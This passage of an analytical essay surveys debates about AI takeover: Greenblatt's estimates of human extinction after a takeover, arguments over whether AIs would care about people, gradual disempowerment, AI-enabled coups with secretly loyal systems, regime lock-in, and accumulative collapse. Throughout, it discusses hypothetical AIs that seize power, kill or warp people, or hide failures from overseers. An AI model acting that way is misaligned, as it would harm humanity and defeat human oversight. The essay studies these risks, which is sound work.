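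Nate Soares rejects this hope in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He considers it a common confusion to think that agents capable of such reasoning would be friendly to one another. Oliver Habryka finds the case from trade stronger than the case from kindness, but somewhat circular, because people can offer an AI something only if they had a real chance of controlling the future themselves, which requires that someone had a chance of solving alignment. Another difficulty is that some buyers might want people to live freely, while others might prefer frozen copies they could study. Nobody has observed any of these buyers, so it is hard to defend even a rough probability that they would save anyone.

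A weak motive to keep people alive might also fail. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a great loss, although Greenblatt points out that such an AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Or an AI might never get round to saving people. Human organisations almost never handle extremely small priorities well when these are unrelated to their main work, and AIs might have the same problem.

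Competition between AIs could be more serious. If several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, one that stopped to build shelters for people might lose a large share of the resources to its rivals. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs as a group gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but a single AI may gain a great deal by expanding before the others. A race might also gradually eliminate the AIs that cared about people. Greenblatt answers that an AI could care about people and still compete as hard as any other, then help them later. He concedes that in an all-out race such an AI might be unable to save anyone and still keep up, but he is fairly optimistic that AIs would reach an agreement before they boiled the oceans.

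### How the estimate works

Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that something would defeat that motive. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 percent chance of a sufficient motive, which he rounds to 70. He also gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that the motive would be large, meaning that an AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people. A motive that large would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15, which raises the result to about 72 percent. AIs also might not want to expand quickly, which improves people's prospects slightly more. He concludes that industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people in about 25 percent of takeovers, and everyone in 15 percent.

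He then adds two smaller risks of extinction. He sees a 4 percent chance that AIs would cause it because they actively wanted to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, and a 5 percent chance that the takeover itself would kill everyone if industrial expansion did not. The three figures add up to 24 percent, or about 25.

Many people could die even if humanity survived. An AI might kill many people to take control, especially if it was too weak to be sure of succeeding otherwise, and earlier failed attempts could kill more. In the 75 percent of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die. The expected share of deaths is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent. This figure averages very different outcomes, so it does not mean that half of humanity is likely to die.

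The result depends mostly on the 85 percent. A reader who commented on the essay could not honestly put the chance that AIs would care even a little above 10 to 15 percent. Most of that came from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1 percent from training. A simplified version of Greenblatt's calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let m be the chance that AIs have some motive to spare people. Assume that everyone dies if they have none, as Greenblatt believes, and that any motive is enough to stop industrial expansion from killing literally everyone. If the two smaller risks stay the same and are independent,

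P(extinction) = 1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95

| Chance of a motive (m) | Where the figure comes from | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Greenblatt's essay | 22% |
| 35% | Greenblatt's later estimate for the AI's own care, ignoring trade | 68% |
| 10–15% | The sceptical reader | 86–91% |

Doubling both of the smaller risks would raise the 22 percent only to 30 percent. Someone can therefore accept nearly all of Greenblatt's reasoning and still expect extinction if they doubt that AIs would have any motive to spare people. The middle row also shows how much of his optimism comes from trade. In the later discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent.

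Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that many takeovers would kill some people and spare the rest. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and that they would either defeat the AI or be exterminated. He compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of those that do kill someone kill everyone on board. If AIs did take over, he would expect about 89 percent of people to die. His point about resistance is good, because Greenblatt's shelters require people to cooperate or to be unable to object. The comparison with air accidents is weaker, since an AI could choose how many people to kill.

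### Whether AIs would care at all

The estimate depends on whether an AI would care about people at all, and all the main participants have at some point put off that question. Yudkowsky says in the sunlight essay that developers can't make a superintelligence care about humanity, but leaves the reasons for "a different and longer argument". Greenblatt lists ways in which an AI might come to care, but ran out of time to discuss them. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to people would kill them. He says little about whether it would be indifferent, only that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, and suggests further reading.

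Christiano objected that Soares had missed the main point of disagreement. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference about people would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Soares replied that he was writing for people who thought an indifferent AI would leave them alone, and that he was not claiming high confidence about the stranger possibilities.

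*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints a longer exchange in which they argued about care itself. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of weak agents that already exist. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only example of an intelligent species, and one example is weak evidence, but it would be surprising to find kindness in humans if it were extremely rare among minds.

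One reply is that people are judging all minds by kindness, a trait they happen to have. Someone who loved art could make the same mistake by assuming that every intelligent species makes art. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind, so people are not asking this just because they are kind themselves.

Another reply is that human kindness depends on accidents of human history. For example, people needed to trade favours, and they understand others by imagining themselves in their place. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that such details would be different in a very different mind, which would end up far from anything people would call nice. Christiano thinks a long list of causes points the other way, because if ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably have their own causes of kindness.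 AIs learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind, which is a more deliberate push towards kindness than humans got from evolution.

Christiano takes one counterargument more seriously. Evolution shaped humans before they were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they get smarter, which might eventually remove any kindness that had no use. But he thinks this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, which is far from obvious when developers are rewarding helpful and harmless behaviour.

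Christiano's argument makes it hard to defend a probability of care close to zero, but it can't support a figure near 85 percent unless trade adds a lot. The behaviour of current AIs doesn't settle the matter either, because an AI that learned from human writing may have picked up some human kindness, or it may have learned to produce kind sentences without having any preference about people.

### Caring in the right way

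Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that an AI could care about people slightly and still not give them a decent future. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, they reject the idea of a single scale from unkind to kind. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time, they argue, doesn't necessarily have 95 percent of the right values. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except a liking for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. They don't expect this to happen, but they use it to show how much damage one missing value could do.

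Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that an AI does want "free people getting what they want", and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might give people a small world that satisfied their desire for revenge as faithfully as their desire for love. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they came to dislike those values. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and they expect that the AI would not care in the first place.

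Soares made the same point in his exchange with Christiano, doubting that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that people who met a young alien civilisation would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to give it what it wanted. Habryka adds that the concept of kindness might change completely as an AI reflected on it. People once cared about the wishes of sky gods, and stopped when their understanding of the world changed. A superintelligence might likewise come to see "what humans want" as a confused idea.

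Christiano finds this unrealistic. Someone who is trying to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people do not want to die. Greenblatt answers Habryka similarly. If reflection destroyed concern for existing beings, humans who reflected for long enough would choose to end humanity, which he considers implausible.

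Soares accepted part of this during the exchange, moving somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them in a direction it preferred. This concession matters because the argument that care would go wrong mainly counts against a good future. Most of the examples about "free people getting what they want" still have people in them. To conclude that people would go extinct, Yudkowsky and Soares need their other claim, that AIs would not care about people at all, which is the claim Christiano's argument challenges most strongly.

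### What might happen to the survivors

Survivors might live on a reserve, which could be the Earth, a set of shelters or a star of their own, while AIs controlled everything else. AIs might not permit this, because people might build a rival superintelligence. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, because the guards would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. Life on the reserve might be comfortable, but people could not stop the AIs if they later decided to end the arrangement.

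An AI might instead scan people's brains and keep them as digital copies. Greenblatt estimates that this could take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. He does not count it as death if the people would accept it on reflection. Soares thinks most people would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and left only a stored copy of their brains. Greenblatt partly agrees, since he counts people as dead if nobody ever runs their copies. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the most plausible way for humanity to live on to be one where an AI keeps records of people, its probes meet aliens in deep space, and the aliens buy the records and run the copies for their own purposes. They don't think this would be a happy ending.

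People might also survive with altered minds. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that AIs would protect people as conservationists protect nature. Humans work hard to save pandas but neglect the giant earwig, and many would change the parasitic insects whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly remove whatever it disliked about people, such as loneliness or music. Greenblatt would count the original people as dead if the changes were large enough, even if the planet were still full of healthy humans.

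Some possible fates are worse than death, such as the futures of vast suffering known as suffering risks. Threats could lead to such a future. If a powerful agent cared about people, an AI could threaten to hurt them unless that agent gave it what it wanted, and it might carry out the threat to show that it was serious. Greenblatt mentions this as an unlikely possibility, but it complicates his argument because the outsiders who might reward an AI for sparing people are the same ones it could threaten.

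An AI could also cause suffering as a by-product. It might run huge numbers of minds for research or labour without caring how they felt. If digital minds can suffer, which is disputed, an AI could create billions of miserable ones with a tiny fraction of its resources. Or an AI might care about people in a distorted way, for instance by satisfying their wish to be cruel to one another. Greenblatt thinks that goals an AI picked up about humans in training could make the future worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than one in which something deliberately maximised suffering.

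People can rank such futures below extinction without holding an unusual theory of value. Extinction would end both suffering and happiness, so a future in which suffering outweighed everything good would be worse than extinction even for someone who gave happiness and suffering equal weight. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might also prefer extinction to some futures in which happiness is more common than suffering. Others would still choose survival because they value humanity's existence for its own sake or hope that the suffering might one day end. Those who would choose extinction may find an AI with a slight interest in humans more frightening than an indifferent one, which would have no reason to keep people alive in order to hurt them.

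## The case for permanent disempowerment without an AI takeover

People could also permanently lose their influence without any AI trying to take it. In gradual disempowerment, they hand over work and decisions to AI systems a little at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until they have almost no say in how the world runs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Alternatively, a small group of people could use obedient AI to seize power and keep it permanently.

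### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but the institutions have also depended on people to do the work. A government that let its whole population starve would soon have no taxpayers or soldiers.

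Institutions' dependence on people may matter more than voting or shopping, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people. If AI removed this dependence, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them do so. History supports the claim that institutions have depended on people, but it can't show directly what they would do if they no longer did.

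### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of the economy for over a century. People therefore do much of the work and buy most of what it produces. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and the customer has earned some too. If AI did the work more cheaply, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted.

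Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become capable of both. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would then lose business to faster rivals. The expectation of automation could also speed up the replacement of workers, since students and employers have little reason to invest in a skill that a machine may soon have.

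In a simplified model that the paper adapts from economists' simulations, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so years of rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ people, machines or both, suggests that steady AI progress could have abrupt effects. Under some conditions, firms reduce their human share continuously as AI improves, but under others each firm is already all-human or all-machine, and the all-human firms disappear once AI production becomes cheaper. The model covers only firms, so it does not show what would happen to people's political power.

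Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. Competition between firms is a good reason to expect extensive automation. It is less certain that AI will replace people in nearly all work, and the argument for permanent disempowerment is much weaker if people keep doing a large share of that work.

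### Culture

Beliefs, customs and works of art compete for attention, and until now they have all needed people to survive and spread. A belief that ruined the community that held it tended to disappear with that community, which put a rough limit on the harm such beliefs could do. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss things with each other, so an idea might one day spread widely even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

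The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so text about Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting. The example therefore shows that AI can reproduce a cultural pattern, but not that the pattern could persist without human interest.

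People would have good reasons to let AI into their cultural lives. It can offer patience and affection that many people don't get from others, and tutoring or therapy on a scale that human professionals can't match. Kulveit and colleagues compare one possible result to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might similarly flourish but have little influence on the world's direction.

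In the worse case, AI-driven culture would manipulate people faster than they could learn to resist it. People have learned to recognise spam, but slowly. This argument is more speculative than the one about jobs, because researchers can measure wages but have no outside standard for judging how well a culture serves the people in it.

### The state

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI did these jobs, governments could do without much of their citizens' cooperation. AI surveillance might also let them stop protests before they grew, and AI-written laws might become too complicated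 for anyone to follow unaided.

Taxes are the clearest example. Suppose a government raises 80 units of revenue a year from workers and 20 from companies. Later, AI companies do most of the work, and the government raises 10 units from workers and 90 from companies.

| Event | When workers pay 80 | When workers pay 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes cut revenue from workers by a tenth | Government loses 8 | Government loses 1 |
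| Schools cost 5 and raise revenue from workers by a tenth | Government gains 3 | Government loses 4 |
| Companies move a tenth of their taxable business abroad | Government loses 2 | Government loses 9 |

At first, the government has a financial reason to avoid strikes and pay for schools. After the change, it has much more reason to worry about upsetting AI companies. It may still build schools, because voters want them or ministers think it is right. But keeping the government responsive would depend more on elections and courts, and a government that wanted to weaken them would have less to lose.

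The best real-world evidence that people could lose power without an AI takeover comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can use the money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite, while citizens who pay no tax tend to be less involved in politics. This doesn't prove that a government's source of income decides the outcome, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and police, so a heavily automated state could depend even less on its people.

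### Why the remedies could weaken together

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People would depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them.

Voters could demand stronger democratic controls, but AI-driven media might increasingly shape what they want. The government could regulate those media, but that would give it more power over what citizens hear about the government. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of the money persuading politicians and the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

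These are good reasons to expect every remedy to have drawbacks, but they don't show that all the remedies would fail. Many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the tobacco industry's lobbying, although they still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes.

### Christiano's earlier version

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The first part is about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. Trial and error can find ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is easy to check. Trial and error is much less useful for helping them work out whether that candidate would create the kind of society they want.

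Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. If police were told to reduce crime and judged their success by the number of complaints, an AI could help them hide their failures and discourage people from complaining. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies but spend their money on advice from AI systems that only made them believe they were having an effect. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. But as the systems grew more complex, people would need AI to improve the measures, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure.

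People would really be getting richer for some of this time, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper". The second part of his essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is a form of takeover.

Christiano presents both parts as what happens if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers succeeded, because companies and states would use obedient AI to compete with one another.

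### Why it might be irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because the process would weaken people's usual means of correcting mistakes. Strikes would have little effect if AI did the work, and the state might be able to predict and prevent protests. Countries that tried to reverse course on their own would also fall behind others economically and militarily.

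Christiano gave another reason in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". Together they would be much more powerful than humans. Almost all the people and AIs active in the world would not want to undo the change, and they could stop anyone who tried.

This is a strong argument that disempowerment would be difficult to reverse, but the claim that it would be permanent is still a conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. Much would depend on whether countries could agree to slow down together. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

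### How it could end in deaths

An economy that no longer needed people might also stop providing for them. AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable. Suppliers might stop maintaining farms or water systems that served customers with little money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path in which AI takes over people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper suggests that, because no single AI causes the harm, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

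Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly lead to extinction. They quote a more definite forecast by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who saw an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually giving up control to AI. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. In his account, automated industries first become able to sustain an economy without humans, and people then die from causes such as pollution, lack of resources or war.

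The step to extinction is the most speculative part of the argument. It requires institutions to stop providing even the little people need to survive. Greenblatt's estimates of how few resources a powerful AI would need to keep people alive also apply here, since welfare payments might take only a tiny fraction of a vast AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human flourishing requires substantial resources, but survival requires far fewer. Their argument supports a prediction of poverty and many deaths more strongly than one of extinction.

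### Whether people could keep control

Some critics think well-aligned AI would solve the problem. If everyone had a capable AI working for them, they could better understand complicated laws and defend their interests. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than human decision-makers, and that refusing to hand decisions to it might be a grave mistake. Giving up direct control over a decision can increase someone's control over the result, as when a patient chooses a good surgeon.

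Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates that represent people faithfully. They doubt that such delegates would be enough, because each AI could follow its instructions while the wider system gradually stopped serving human interests. A personal AI might be able to explain to someone why their government no longer needed them, but have no way to influence what the government did.

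Another objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite its land and strong starting position. But this example is better evidence that people could lose relative influence than that they could lose everything, because people can lose their dominance and remain rich. For the owners of AI companies to lose everything, they would also have to lose their property or own it in name only.

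Matthew Barnett draws a different lesson from the same history. Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people do not generally regard the decline of the aristocracy as bad, and asks whether a peaceful decline in human power could be good too. But the aristocracy lost its power to other people, so the comparison persuades only those who think that what AI systems want or create matters in a similar way. 80,000 Hours' career-advice profile *Gradual disempowerment* accepts that people might live happily in a society run by benevolent AI, or might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems they considered worthy descendants. Its concern is that people might give up control unintentionally, in a way that few of them would endorse.

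Rich countries already support many people who do not work, including children and pensioners. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would suddenly leave people with nothing once they stopped being productive. It is a weaker reason to expect the support to last for ever, because pensioners vote, many of them have paid taxes for decades, and they have working relatives who expect to grow old. Nobody has tested whether the support would continue if almost no one worked.

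### Whether people could respond in time

A slow problem gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it starts, and will be able to use powerful AI to help. It contrasts this with AI takeovers and human coups, where the danger may become obvious only when it is too late. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, an essay about how people avoid the argument, says that people are often short-sighted but sometimes act against their immediate incentives.

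Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could notice the problem and still lack the power to fix it. The firms and governments that gain most from AI at each stage would have the most influence over the response, and early adopters would see what was happening as success. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI advisers. The share price falls because the advisers' strategy was better, and the directors learn not to overrule them again.

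*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A war, a shortage of computer chips or public resistance could interrupt it. This makes the outcome less certain, but a temporary interruption would only delay disempowerment unless people used the time to change the incentives behind it.

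80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely any of these scenarios are. This uncertainty is reasonable because the argument combines well-supported claims about competition with untested claims about how institutions would behave. A serious loss of relative influence seems easier to argue for than a permanent one.

### Attempts to measure the process

If the decline is gradual, it should be possible to track. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

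Work from 2026 has not produced an agreed measure of disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale of human agency that runs from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. They leave open how that influence is distributed among people, so a single score could hide a great deal of inequality. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even within the armed forces, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that they might then detect the process early by tracking trends. Without such methods, small losses of control could go unnoticed until people had given up their authority.

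*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for an early form of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It studies cases where an assistant could distort someone's view of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Merely following an AI's advice does not count. Such influence could contribute to society-wide disempowerment through work. Workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the AI quietly changed the values behind a team's work, and the team still won because it was faster, important work could drift away from human values while people were still doing some of it. This is a possible mechanism, and distorted conversations are not yet evidence that society as a whole is losing control.

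### How a small group could seize power

A few people could use AI to take control from everyone else permanently. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this possibility in *AI-enabled coups*. People who wanted to seize power have always needed many others to help them, or at least to stand aside. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, a small group might need far fewer helpers.

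Davidson and colleagues are particularly worried about AI systems that put loyalty to a leader above the law. They also worry that a developer could give a system a secret loyalty that nobody else detects, or that a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI. A head of government might use such systems to escape legal limits, while a company executive might use them to overthrow the government. In either case, the AI could be working as the person in charge intended.

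A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control them at the same time. If the systems were misaligned, the plotters would have done much of the work of an AI takeover for them. Such a coup leads to lasting human rule only if the plotters' AI is loyal as well as capable.

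### Why such a regime might last

Past dictatorships have all ended, so a coup alone would not cause permanent disempowerment. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make a regime far more stable than any in the past. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Lock-in happens when an important feature of the long-term future is uncertain before a certain time and much less uncertain afterwards.

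They think an institution that used AGI could preserve its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Each of the things that have brought down or changed past regimes might become weaker:

| Source of change | Past example | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A regime that dominated the world would have no strong rival |
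| The ruler's death | Succession changed the ideology of communist governments in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and better medicine might keep rulers alive |
| Defection | Soldiers have launched coups or let them succeed | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |
| Revolt | Revolutions have overthrown governments | AI surveillance could find opponents before they became a threat |
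| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A regime that already had overwhelming power could survive or suppress such changes |

The ruler's death may matter less than people expect. The report mentions an analysis that found the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons first, so a longer life would help them little while they still depended on human supporters. Replacing those supporters with AI seems much more important, because it would deal with defection and make revolt harder.

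The regime would also have to keep its goals from changing. It could store them in AI systems, keep many copies in different places and correct errors by majority vote. If each of three copies independently had a 1 percent chance of an error, the chance that a majority were wrong would be about 0.03 percent. With five copies, it would be about 0.001 percent. More copies make it extremely unlikely that accidental errors would corrupt a majority, but they do not help if all the copies share the same flaw.

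AI systems might also change their values as they learned. To prevent this, the regime could restart earlier versions and ask them to judge difficult decisions, or regularly test the systems in use. As a last resort, it could ban research and philosophy that might lead anyone to reconsider its goals.

Forethought is more confident about storing information and suppressing rivals than about keeping AI systems loyal. If companies kept building more powerful systems without anyone solving the loyalty problem, it expects misaligned AI to end up ruling instead. It argues that lock-in is feasible but says little about how likely anyone is to bring it about. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* is similarly cautious, calling its author's earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

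A regime that was not perfectly stable at first could still become permanent. It might secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for centuries, without ever choosing a moment to fix the future for good. The same could happen after a gradual loss of human influence, if the AI-run institutions that replaced people became steadily harder to change. Lock-in could also protect something worth keeping. Forethought suggests that people might build an institution that resisted every source of change except a few they had approved, such as democratic voting.

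## The case for civilisational collapse, and whether people would recover

A regime that lasted forever would need institutions that kept working, but AI might instead weaken institutions until civilisation collapsed. On this view, AI makes wars more likely, attacks easier and essential services more fragile, and human actions then cause much of the damage. This could happen without any AI system deciding to bring civilisation down.

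Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers how likely several AI catastrophes were. Based on the median answers, researchers assigned about 40 percent of the probability to war, misuse and "other" scenarios. But their median confidence in their estimates was only 2 out of 7, so the survey shows little more than that they took these scenarios seriously.

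### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers the fullest account of how AI could contribute to a collapse without intending one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Decisive risks involve a sudden, enormous event, such as a misaligned superintelligence seizing the world's resources. Accumulative risks involve many smaller harms that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, through many greenhouse gas emissions that each make little difference.

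In the decisive case, one AI system can reach almost everything, and each gain in power helps it make the next. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage a part of society, such as finance or the news, and damage to one part weakens the others. Gradual disempowerment differs from both because institutions keep working but stop serving people.

An ordinary shock could bring down a system that had survived many like it. Suppose a power network has 100 units of capacity and needs 75 to keep hospitals and water pumps running. Every shock destroys 10 units, and engineers restore 9 of them before the next one. The first shock leaves 90 units and the sixteenth leaves 75. The seventeenth leaves 74, and the hospitals and pumps stop.

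Kasirzadeh contrasts this view with Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The two may disagree less than it seems, because the seventeenth shock is also a decisive event. The difference matters more for prevention, because someone who watched only for an unusually large shock would miss the sixteen incomplete repairs that made an ordinary one fatal.

The philosopher Vredenburgh also uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne needs to allow for more of the ways a threat to humanity could arise.

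### Kasirzadeh's example

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a fictional world of 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for five harms, none of which would end civilisation alone: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In one scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible by 2040 for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves and stop trusting their governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with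 separate financial systems, while AI trading programs make markets more volatile.

The collapse then happens in five steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents and leaves billions of people in the dark.
2. The blackouts cause economic crashes, and the markets, which were already unstable, collapse.
3. People protest and riot. Years of disinformation have taught them to distrust one another and the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order.
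4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make errors that were minor in normal times but now do serious damage.
5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The example shows how earlier harms could make a disaster harder to contain. A society with reliable news and trusted officials would cope better with the same blackout. But an attack that cuts the power on three continents at once might cause a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The example would support the accumulative view better if a routine power cut set off the same sequence.

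The claim that a collapse would be permanent has less support. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could become global, but it doesn't explain why nobody would ever rebuild, as economies and supply chains did after the pandemic.

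Martin reaches a similar conclusion about what he calls "decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without a single destructive war or a takeover. He rates decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has "no obvious path to existential catastrophe" except through the spread of dangerous weapons. In one of his stories, a computer virus spreads through a network of connected AI services, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Recovery is slow because experts have to rebuild the damaged systems, but they succeed. Martin's ratings are first impressions rather than detailed analysis, but he does identify the gap in the argument between decay and existential catastrophe.

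### How AI could contribute

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the causes of AI catastrophes into four groups:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause harm.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control to it.
- **Organisational risks:** accidents happen because AI systems, and the organisations that build and use them, are complex.
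- **Rogue AIs:** people fail to control AI systems more intelligent than they are.

People could also lose control of AI through malicious use, which includes deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents. But malicious use, racing and accidents could all contribute to a collapse even if every AI system remained a tool. They could also make one another worse. For example, a country racing its rivals might neglect the security that would keep a dangerous system away from terrorists.

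**Nuclear war.** Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examine whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. They think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to do so soon, because they can't yet compete on cost with existing weapons of mass destruction. They are more worried about AI in and around nuclear weapons and their command systems. An automated system could misjudge an enemy's actions or make a government doubt that its weapons still deterred an attack.

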